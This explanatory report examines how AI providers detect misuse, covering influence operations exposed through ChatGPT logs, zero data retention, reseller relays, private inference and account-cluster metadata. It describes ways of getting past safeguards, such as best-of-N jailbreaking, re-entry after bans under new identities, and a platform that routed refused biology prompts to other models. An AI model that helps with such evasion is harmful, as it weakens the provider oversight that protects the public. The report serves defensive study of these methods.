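Providers can attach a provenance label to files. The common standard, C2PA, stores a signed note in the file's metadata recording, for example, that Claude made or processed an image. The cryptographic signature lets software detect tampering with the labeled file. Unlike a text watermark, the note is separate from the content, so a screenshot or a conversion to another format can remove it.

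Labels are most useful when the platform distributing the content checks for them. PPC Land reports that YouTube uses C2PA metadata and SynthID marks to label AI material automatically, even if the uploader doesn't disclose it. This might have helped with the Bangladeshi videos if the image generators had marked their pictures and the marks had survived editing. The videos would not have carried Claude's text label, because Claude wrote only the scripts and prompts.

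### Why a mark does little in a private chat

One researcher with a detector can check a public post for everyone who reads it, but in a private chat, someone in the conversation has to do the checking. Ball points out that a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

Most recipients can't check text. Anthropic offers a free tool for reading the labels on files, but its text detector is in private preview for eligible organizations, such as regulators, police, fact-checkers and researchers, and for some businesses. Wider access would help recipients, but it would also let a propagandist rewrite a post until the detector found nothing.

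WhatsApp can't run the check on its servers because it can't read the messages. It could build a detector into the app, but a secret key on billions of phones would not stay secret for long. The app could instead send the text to the AI provider for checking, which would give up some of the privacy that encryption provides. Chat messages are also short, so a detector might need to combine many of them from the same sender.

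Even a reliable detector that anyone could use would help only if the recipient were suspicious enough to check. When Claude impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram, his contacts thought they were talking to someone they knew, so they had no reason to check.

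## When the provider sees the paperwork but not the propaganda

A provider can match its model's outputs to public posts only if the model wrote those posts. In some of OpenAI's cases, the operators produced most of their propaganda without ChatGPT and used ChatGPT to edit the reports they sent to their superiors. OpenAI could read a description of the whole operation, but it needed outside evidence to find out how much of the description was true.

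OpenAI published the most detailed case of this kind in February 2026, after banning a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user regularly asked the model to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad.

### A refused plan, then a status report

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon after became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

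The draft plan had six parts:

1. Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi.
2. Attack her stance on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians from fake accounts in the names of foreign residents.
3. Stir up complaints about the cost of living, using fake accounts and real local internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Direct anger at American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China.
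6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped entering prompts for a while. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report's five main topics matched the first five parts of the plan and no longer included Inner Mongolia, the original grievance.

The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT within about two weeks, so the refusal can't have delayed it much, if at all. But the refused request gave OpenAI a useful record of a plan that predated the campaign. Someone who only writes up an operation afterwards might be describing posts they had seen on X, but this user set out the campaign's themes before the earliest trace of it that investigators could find.

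### From a hashtag to the posts

According to the status report, the operation had launched a set of hashtags, including a Japanese one that means "right-wing symbiont". That phrase made an excellent search term because hardly anyone else would think of it. A search for Takaichi's name would have returned an enormous number of unrelated posts.

Investigators found a small number of posts with the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, the earliest from late October. The posters used memes to accuse Takaichi of far-right connections or to complain about the effect of US tariffs on Japanese agriculture. Many of the accounts were also created in late October.

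In November, a second hashtag appeared with the same meaning in more idiomatic Japanese. A YouTube channel created on October 27 used both hashtags on different versions of one video, so the operators had probably corrected their own wording.

Almost nobody saw any of this. By November 28, none of those YouTube videos had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically got no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI was looking only at posts that had survived, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. But those accounts had little time to find an audience, so including their posts probably wouldn't change the results much.

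The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators seem to have used another company's image model or one of their own. If OpenAI had searched its records for text or images matching the posts, it would presumably have found nothing.

A website name led investigators to older activity. The user described a site that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That exact phrase was the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, which fits what OpenAI believed about the ChatGPT user.

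One X account also connected the Takaichi campaign with the harassment of dissidents. It posted five tweets with the hashtag on November 19. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January 2025 to a post by Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", who had cited a study by the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group, and the user had separately described attacks on both. A single account is thin evidence, but we would expect to see it if the same organization ran both campaigns.

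### Claims with and without outside traces

OpenAI tried to check many of the user's other claims. The results varied a lot:

| The user's claim | What OpenAI could find | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | A Voice of America report on such a campaign in August 2023; an obituary from an X account posing as his funeral committee | Who ran the X account |
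| Operators provoked the dissident Hui Bo on X, then filed thousands of reports against his replies | X had restricted his account by November 29, 2025 | Whether anyone filed the reports, and whether they caused the restriction |
| Operators created fake dissident accounts on Bluesky | Five accounts resembling Hui's, all created on December 5, 2024 | Who created them |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No public trace | Whether it happened |
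| Operators sent a social media platform forged documents from a US county court | No public trace | Whether it happened, and which platform received them |

X could probably settle the question about Hui, since it has the user reports and knows why it restricted him. The claim about immigration officials is harder to check. The user didn't name the dissident, and if the encounter happened in person or by phone, it may have left no record that a technology company could search.

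OpenAI also couldn't verify how large the effort was. The user wrote of 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. Some reports described teams running AI models on their own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

The user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. This low figure deserves more trust because an official who was inventing results would probably have invented better ones, although superiors may have cared only about the number of posts. Even the 150 may not have been real successes, because an operation with thousands of accounts can supply 300 shares itself.

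The user also claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. Li, Hui and a pro-Taiwan account the user had named were still active on November 30, so the operation had not silenced those three. The claim could still be true of others, and low view counts are a poor guide to how it feels to receive threats or find one's own obituary online.

### Dark Clark: running a research center from ChatGPT

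In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described another case in which office work exposed the operation. People in Russia had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior about their activities in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny, in most instances OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

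OpenAI called the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led the Social Research Center. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Its staff were real people in Latin America, and OpenAI thinks they did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

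The articles would have given an investigator little evidence of Russian control, because most of the staff were doing honest work. The evidence came from the paperwork. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the operators discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing. Someone who was only watching the center or working for it would have had little reason to write reports on those subjects.

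The Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that Russian ChatGPT users promoted in 2026, was easier to expose from outside. Nearly all the articles that OpenAI sampled from its website were copies. One came from the Migration Policy Institute, and the website credited it to an Australian professor of food science. Anyone could have discovered this with a search engine. The institute also listed UNICEF as a partner, but UNICEF denied the partnership, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

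An investigator could not have checked the Social Research Center's original articles as easily. Without the operators' reports, the investigator would have needed a suspicious employee, a payment record or some mistake by "Mia Clark".

### Why Dark Clark received a 5

OpenAI based its Category 5 rating largely on an episode in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from a fake address in the name of Lima's regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools supposedly complied and sent back photographs.

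The operators then claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press, and OpenAI found matching stories. NPR reports that a Polish article led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The politician's response put the operation in Category 5, which requires amplification by high-profile people.

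The operation's other fakes also drew public responses:

- **Ecuador:** In March, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.
- **Bolivia:** During protests in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee. It claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

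An official denial is a fairly good sign that a rumor has spread beyond its original audience, because governments usually ignore rumors that few people have heard. It is weaker evidence when the rumor concerns a city's water supply, because officials might deny that quickly even if only a few people had shared it.

OpenAI's rating of 5 seems about right. A higher rating could be argued for, since Category 6 includes concrete action and at least one school apparently held an event. But the school acted on a forged instruction that the operators had sent it directly, not because a story had spread, and the Polish politician only made a suggestion.

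A remark from one politician can raise an operation to Category 5, however many people heard it, so Dark Clark's rating doesn't mean that it reached more people than operations with lower scores. OpenAI put the "Fish Food" posts at the top end of Category 3, despite Rybar's large following.

### Boasting to the boss

OpenAI caught the Dark Clark operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. It warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value."

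Some of the claims are hard to interpret even with outside evidence. According to Lautman, the operators took credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Others had linked both to Politology, a Russian influence organization that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's operations. The operators may have belonged to Politology and been telling the truth, or they may have read about its work and claimed it as their own.

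Johnson notes that they also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organization. This suggests a connection, but employees don't usually need to ask a chatbot about their employer. They could have been contractors, competitors, or staff checking what outsiders knew. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Politology.

The Peruvian episode has a milder version of the same problem. A local outlet, *Extra*, reported that one school had held such an event, but the operators claimed that several had. The operators also said they had placed stories in the Peruvian press, so *Extra*'s article may not be independent of them. A copy of the email from a school that received it would be much better evidence.

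An outside trace can show that an event happened without showing who caused it. The Takaichi hashtag is more convincing than most because almost nobody had seen the posts, so the user could hardly have learned about it from the news. A widely reported success is easier for investigators to confirm, but also easier for an ambitious official to falsely claim. Internal reports therefore tend to give the most reliable attribution for the campaigns that mattered least, unless investigators also have plans or drafts from before the event.

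Evidence from outside the provider's platform can mislead even when no employee has exaggerated. OpenAI (2025) originally put "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because of the partnerships with British websites that turned out to be fictional.

Not every employee exaggerates, and employees have some reason to be accurate when a superior can check a hashtag. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian "underlings" were using AI to do less work, like many other people. If so, many of the reports may be routine summaries, with the exaggeration mostly in the parts about impact.

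### Models that nobody else can watch

If Chinese police units were running DeepSeek and Qwen themselves, as the user reported, neither OpenAI nor the models' developers would have seen the prompts. Both models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained models as files anyone can download. When someone runs those files on their own computer, no outside company can screen requests, read the conversations or close an account. The downloaded model may still refuse some requests, but whoever downloaded it can retrain it to comply.

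CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, appears to have worked this way. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network had added at least 200 sites since March of that year and was generating articles with self-hosted, uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. Neither Meta, which made the original model, nor OpenAI had access to the prompts CopyCop gave these models.

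Researchers could still follow the network because its websites were public. They could compare domains, hosting and site designs, and look for text a model had left behind. In 2024, Recorded Future found CopyCop articles that still contained the operators' instructions about which political slant to take. An editor could have removed the instructions in seconds, but a network that publishes automatically across many sites may have no one checking articles first.

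This kind of investigation finds the propaganda but misses the paperwork, the reverse of OpenAI's position in the Takaichi case. Investigators can't learn from a website about the refused plan, the staff numbers or the targets that the operators gave up on. If the operators of a romance scam ran their own model, investigators might not even have a public website to study.

### What refusals and bans achieve

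The Takaichi case supports a pessimistic view that strict enforcement through refusals and bans mostly moves misuse to places where nobody can observe it. OpenAI's model refused, but the campaign went ahead, and the operators apparently had other models available.

A ban also comes too late for anything the user has already built, because software that Claude helped write can run without Claude. Anthropic faced this problem with a surveillance system in Mali, where banning the user stopped Claude's help with the design but not the deployed system.

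Bans do more when an operation depends on the model every day. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild any that was detected until the detections stopped. If the group lost access to Claude, it would have to connect its workflow to another model or rebuild the malware by hand, and defenders could catch up in the meantime. The ban would not remove malware from already infected computers.

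The main reply to the displacement argument is that moving has costs, and operators' own behavior suggests that they would rather not pay them:

- In the June 2026 case about American data centers, OpenAI said that the Chinese operators had used American rather than Chinese models for reasons it didn't know, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026).
- Researchers at INPACT, a group that investigates Wagner's successors, found invoices showing that Politology had paid for access to both ChatGPT and Claude, as Lautman reports.
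- In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban. It was using ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models.

People who use VPNs and open new accounts to get back to a model presumably find it better or more convenient than the alternatives. But even a small advantage would explain their return, since a subscription is cheap and a new account may take a few minutes. Their return also shows that bans are easy to get around.

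Moving to another model is probably much harder for some tasks than others. For short political comments, a small open model on one good graphics card may be enough. Replacing the agents that rebuilt GTG-20006's malware would take a more capable model and more engineering. Language skills could matter too. The first Takaichi hashtag was in slightly unnatural Japanese, and the operators took until November to change it. That might be a minor drawback of working without ChatGPT, though it could just as easily have been one official's poor Japanese.

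Refusing some requests while allowing others may give a provider more information than blocking everything. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), its models refused to help another group of Chinese users write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying. OpenAI still learned from the group's requests whom they were trying to harass. In the Takaichi case, if ChatGPT had also refused to polish the status reports, the user would have had to edit their own prose, and OpenAI would have missed most of what it learned about the operation.

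This is an awkward argument for leaving accounts open, because the provider would be knowingly helping people who harass dissidents. Editing a report is fairly minor help, and the information the provider gains may be worth more than the time the editing saves the user. It would be much harder to justify letting somebody generate threats in order to learn where they send them. The information also becomes harder to get once the provider publishes it. Other officials can read how investigators used the hashtag, then leave hashtags out of their own reports or have DeepSeek edit them instead.

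## Requests the provider cannot keep or trace: zero data retention and resellers

OpenAI could compare the Takaichi plan with the later status reports because it had stored both and knew they came from the same account. Providers often lack one of these advantages. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider normally has no stored text to compare. A reseller sends many people's requests through accounts it controls, so the provider may have the text without knowing who wrote it. In September 2026, Anthropic described a case that involved both ZDR and a reseller.

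### A research platform with a ZDR channel

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had also blocked every related exchange. Anthropic still decided to investigate because of the application's subject and because it seemed to come from civilian researchers who planned to do the work at a military institute.

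It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and sent requests through a zero data retention service to hide their content. The blocked request would normally have gone through that service too, but apparently did not.

The platform's developers also did much of their work outside that channel, through resellers and fake accounts. Anthropic could therefore learn that the developers saw the researchers as customers who disliked being blocked, and that they had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

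Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers kept reaching Claude through "ZDR partners", presumably businesses with ZDR arrangements that offer Claude to their own customers.

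The developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and tested the change with prompts that Claude normally rejects. The test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Honest developers have that problem too, so a classifier would have had little basis for flagging the requests.

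Any harmful step would happen in a laboratory, where AI companies can't observe it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm, and says similar work could help develop vaccines and treatments. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research outputs, so Anthropic inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. That inference seems reasonable, but it again rests on documents, and this time investigators had no unusual hashtag to search for. Outsiders can't check the inference because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

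### What a classifier can do without storage

The classifiers still run under zero data retention. They can read a request in the server's memory while the model processes it, and block it before the system deletes the text.

Anthropic keeps classifier results from ZDR customers to enforce its rules, even when it doesn't keep the text itself. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may also keep these customers' flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. If the grant application had been sent under ZDR, the block might still have led Anthropic to keep a copy.

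The main loss is therefore everything the classifiers did not flag. To tell whether a blocked request was a misunderstanding, an investigator would look at what the user had asked for during the previous week, but under ZDR there may be no record of it.

Zero data retention also prevents the provider from correcting its mistakes later. With stored traffic, it can run an improved classifier over last month's requests and find what the old one missed. In another of Anthropic's biological cases, a reseller's customer had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was protective. Anthropic found the application anyway, but if the customer had had zero data retention, there would have been no stored copy to review later.

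Some misuse shows only when the provider links several requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

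The provider could detect this attack by counting blocked requests, without storing any prompts, at least if the attacker used one account. Almost all of the 300 attempts would fail, and each failure would leave a classifier result, which weakens the argument for storing content.

The better argument concerns requests that no classifier should block. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack. In a real case from Anthropic, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude for price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which all looked mundane. The manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

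A system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It doesn't have to retain the full text. A running risk score for each account reveals much less about the customer, but it reflects only what the classifier was checking for when each request arrived. If investigators learn in June that a certain institute matters, they can't use May's scores to find out who mentioned it.

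### Retention terms in late 2026

"Zero retention" has a good many exceptions, and the terms differ by company, model and the route by which a request arrives.

| Arrangement | What happens to content | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Abuse-monitoring logs may hold it for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring | Stays out of those logs | Suspected child sexual abuse images, which staff review |
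| Anthropic API, standard setting | 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API with ZDR | Not stored after the reply | Up to 2 years if flagged; legal duties |
| Anthropic's strongest models | At least 30 days | Temporary ZDR for some customers; storage in the customer's own cloud |
| Claude run by Amazon (Bedrock) or Google | The cloud company's terms apply | For the strongest models, 30 days in the cloud company's systems |

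Anthropic can keep the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, well after the chats themselves have gone.

ZDR also covers only some features. It doesn't cover data that a customer puts through Anthropic's file storage or batch processing, and consumer subscriptions don't qualify. That is probably one reason Anthropic could see the platform developer's work after the bans, when the developer had moved to consumer accounts.

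OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for a customer's zero data retention arrangement. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing. Advance notice is sensible when an honest company has one dangerous user, but it would warn an operator like the one Anthropic was investigating.

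When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data under its own retention terms. On Microsoft's Foundry and some other cloud versions, Anthropic processes the data. If a group spread its accounts across several of these services, its records would sit with different companies, and none could link them all on its own.

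On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company extended the rule to version 5.1 of both models in August and version 5.2 in November.

Anthropic has not published evidence of how much the rule helps. It may reasonably care most about its strongest models, but the misuse cases it disclosed in September all involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one). Those less capable models remain available under ZDR, so the rule wouldn't have closed the research platform's route.

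### Leaving the records with the customer

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on reasoning puzzles, wouldn't run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions.

In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests while keeping zero data retention (ZDR) in place. Axios contrasted it with Anthropic in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it was in public beta by late November.

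OpenAI's system has begun reaching customers in phases. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of the technical guide, describes roughly these steps:

1. A classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or the system selects it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the exchange and writes it to storage that the customer controls, where it has to stay for 30 days.
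3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the location, but no copy.
4. Automated software reviews related exchanges together. If it finds a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert.

The selection in step 1 limits what the system can find later. Suppose an operation uses 50 requests that no classifier refers, and the system samples 1% of such traffic. The chance that it has stored at least two of the 50 is about 9%. OpenAI's actual sampling rate may be much higher and could vary between customers.

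Anthropic's design analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Customers can choose to store the data in their own cloud accounts and have no Anthropic employee review it. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them.

Alerting the customer should work well when the customer is a victim. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen AI API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The key's owner would have had a strong reason to act on an alert, and could have told at once that the requests didn't come from its own staff.

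Alerting the customer would work badly if the customer ran the operation. The platform's developers were already testing which prompts Claude refused, and a detailed alert would have shown them what else to avoid. If the alert went to an honest zero data retention (ZDR) partner, the partner would have to notice that something was wrong with a paying customer, then decide to tell Anthropic.

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia said that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it. A large bank has security staff who can investigate, but a small company that resells access to a chatbot may not have any.

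### How a reseller hides the user

Even a provider that keeps every request may not know who wrote it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

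That is an average of about 56 requests per account, or between five and six a day. Many ordinary users send more. An investigator who looked at one account at a time would have seen a light user in Singapore, but the requests might have come from an engineer in China who had never opened an Anthropic account.

The relay also scatters each person's history. If Moonshot assigned requests to accounts at random, someone who sent 100 of them would appear on about 99 different accounts. Each account would in turn contain a jumble of requests from dozens of strangers. A monitoring system that adds up evidence by account could then miss a dangerous user and also suspect an account because several harmless people happened to share it. (Moonshot may have kept each conversation on one account, which would make the problem smaller.)

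Bans work poorly for the same reason. They remove part of the reseller's capacity, but the user may not notice. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute a whole network to one organization, partly from metadata, before acting against it.

Content can still identify some users. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person being tracked was behaving abnormally. The account details would not have shown this. If Moonshot had obtained a zero data retention arrangement and the classifiers had flagged nothing, Anthropic would have had neither the user's identity nor the content.

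Resellers are bad for users' privacy too. Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges to train its own models, and Anthropic says operators of proxy services often store and sell conversations. A promise of zero retention from Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't bind a middleman who has already copied the request.

### Identifiers, identity checks and trusted access

An honest API customer can label each request with a code for the user who sent it, without revealing the user's name. Because each user keeps the same code, the provider can combine evidence about that user across requests and block them without cutting off the customer's other users.

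The code should be random or computed with a secret key. If the customer just hashes email addresses, anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them and look for matches.

Anthropic also lets API customers send it profiles of their end customers. The profiles contain no prompts or outputs, and Anthropic keeps them until the API customer deletes them, even if that customer has ZDR. They could therefore link sessions after the text is gone. But the API customer supplies the profiles, and Moonshot could have invented a new end customer for every request. Such profiles are most reliable when the API customer's business depends on knowing its users, as a bank's does.

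Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it detects signs of unauthorized resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it can ban anyone who fails to provide it. This makes a network of 5,380 accounts much more expensive to run, since each account might need a document and a willing person. But a passed check doesn't prove that the same person is using the account. The research platform's operator regained access through subscriptions under new identities, although Anthropic doesn't say whether those accounts had faced a check.

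In a trusted-access program, the provider examines an applicant's institution and purpose as well as their name, then offers approved applicants capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. Mythos 5, for example, is available only to approved partners. Anthropic concluded from its biological cases that such programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent when the information has both good and bad uses.

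But the researchers in those cases were working scientists, often at real institutions, and many could have presented accurate credentials. It would have been harder to decide whether to trust the institution. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding all those institutions would mainly have stopped harmless work, but admitting them would have meant taking their word about the rest.

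An approved user can also lend out an account or lose control of it. Anthropic therefore wants some data retention alongside trusted access, so it can check whether people use the model for what they said they would.

### Private inference in protected hardware

A customer with zero data retention has to trust the provider to delete the data, and the provider's systems can still read each request while they process it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the same objection to the new monitoring schemes, because the company's software has to decrypt the content to scan it, even if employees can't see it.

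Private inference tries to keep the operator from reading requests at all. A typical design works like this:

1. The server's processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the operator can't read, and loads the model and the safety software into it.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called remote attestation.
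3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software that outsiders have inspected. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only the protected area can open it.
4. The model answers inside the protected area, which encrypts the reply before sending it back.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such methods can improve both safety and privacy. Tetali leads an OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, so this is an advocate's view, but the basic claim is sound. A classifier can run inside the protected area and block a request there. The software could also count an account's blocked requests, or keep an encrypted history to compare sessions.

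The software would then send the provider a short alert. With ten categories and four severity levels, there are 40 possible alerts, so each carries a little over five bits of information. That is enough to encode "biology, severe" but not a sentence of the prompt.

That limit protects the customer, but it could also have hidden the military institute in the research-platform case. Anthropic investigated because of the combination of the subject and the institute. An alert would have reported the subject, but the software may not have been set to look for the institute.

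Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Every new classifier changes the fingerprint, so someone has to inspect the software again before users can trust it. Providers also prefer to keep their classifiers secret, because an attacker with a copy can practice evading it. They might solve this by letting a few auditors inspect the software privately, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

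In an appeal, the provider can't look at the exchange to see whether the alert was a mistake. The customer would have to disclose the exchange, and could edit it first. A version of message franking might help, in which the protected area stamps each exchange so that the provider could later confirm that the customer had disclosed the real one.

Private inference does not help the provider trace requests sent through resellers. A relay can encrypt its customers' requests like any other user, and the alerts would still identify the relay's accounts rather than its customers.

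### Confidentiality against investigation

Most businesses that want ZDR have ordinary reasons. Hospitals hold medical records, lawyers have to protect privileged documents, and banks handle information that could move markets. Rules often restrict who may see such material, so careful reviewers at the provider may not be enough. Anthropic says that by default its staff cannot read the conversations it keeps from its strongest models, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

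Those controls limit snooping by employees, but they protect less against a court order, and a thief who broke in might get around them. In 2025, a court in *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. A government looking for dissidents or journalists' sources could make similar demands. The Moonshot case shows how sensitive the material can be, since an American company now held records of the movements of the person in the Chengdu footage, presumably without that person's knowledge.

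Providers also decide for themselves what counts as misuse, and they can change that definition after a customer has handed over data. A fixed deletion date limits how far back they can apply a new definition.

Deleting conversations can hurt honest users as well as investigators. A reviewer who can read the conversation can clear a user the classifier wrongly flagged. If only the classifier's category and severity level remain, the provider may have to risk either banning an innocent customer or ignoring a real threat.

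The right arrangement probably depends more on who the customer is than on how sensitive the data is. If a bank knows which employee sent each request and has people to investigate alerts, it can reasonably keep the records itself. The case for zero data retention is much weaker when the customer resells access to people it has barely checked, because then perhaps no one has both the records and the user's name.

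Anthropic's current terms leave some of this risk in place. While it introduces the new safeguards, Anthropic is offering eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models for their own internal use. It also lets certain products built on Claude extend that option to their business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The research platform's users kept their access through partners like these, so the remaining risk depends largely on how carefully the partners check their customers.

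## Finding misuse from patterns of use: what experiments show

A provider that can't identify its users or keep all their requests can still look for patterns of use. It can find some from metadata alone, but needs summaries of the requests or their full text to find others.

| What the provider uses | Examples | What it can reveal | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Volume, timing, payment cards, shared network addresses | That accounts belong together, or that software runs them | What the accounts are for |
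| Content in summary | "Requests for keywords about one product", with the number of accounts | That many accounts are doing the same thing | Exact wording; anything rare |
| Full content | Prompts, replies, files, commands to tools | Plans, targets, forged documents | Whether anyone used the output, and what happened next |

### Account clusters in the distillation cases

Some of the clearest published examples of using metadata to detect misuse involve illicit distillation, the covert use of one model's outputs to train a competing one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

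DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, meaning that software was spreading one large job over many accounts. An investigator could notice most of this without reading any prompts. Metadata also helped Anthropic trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

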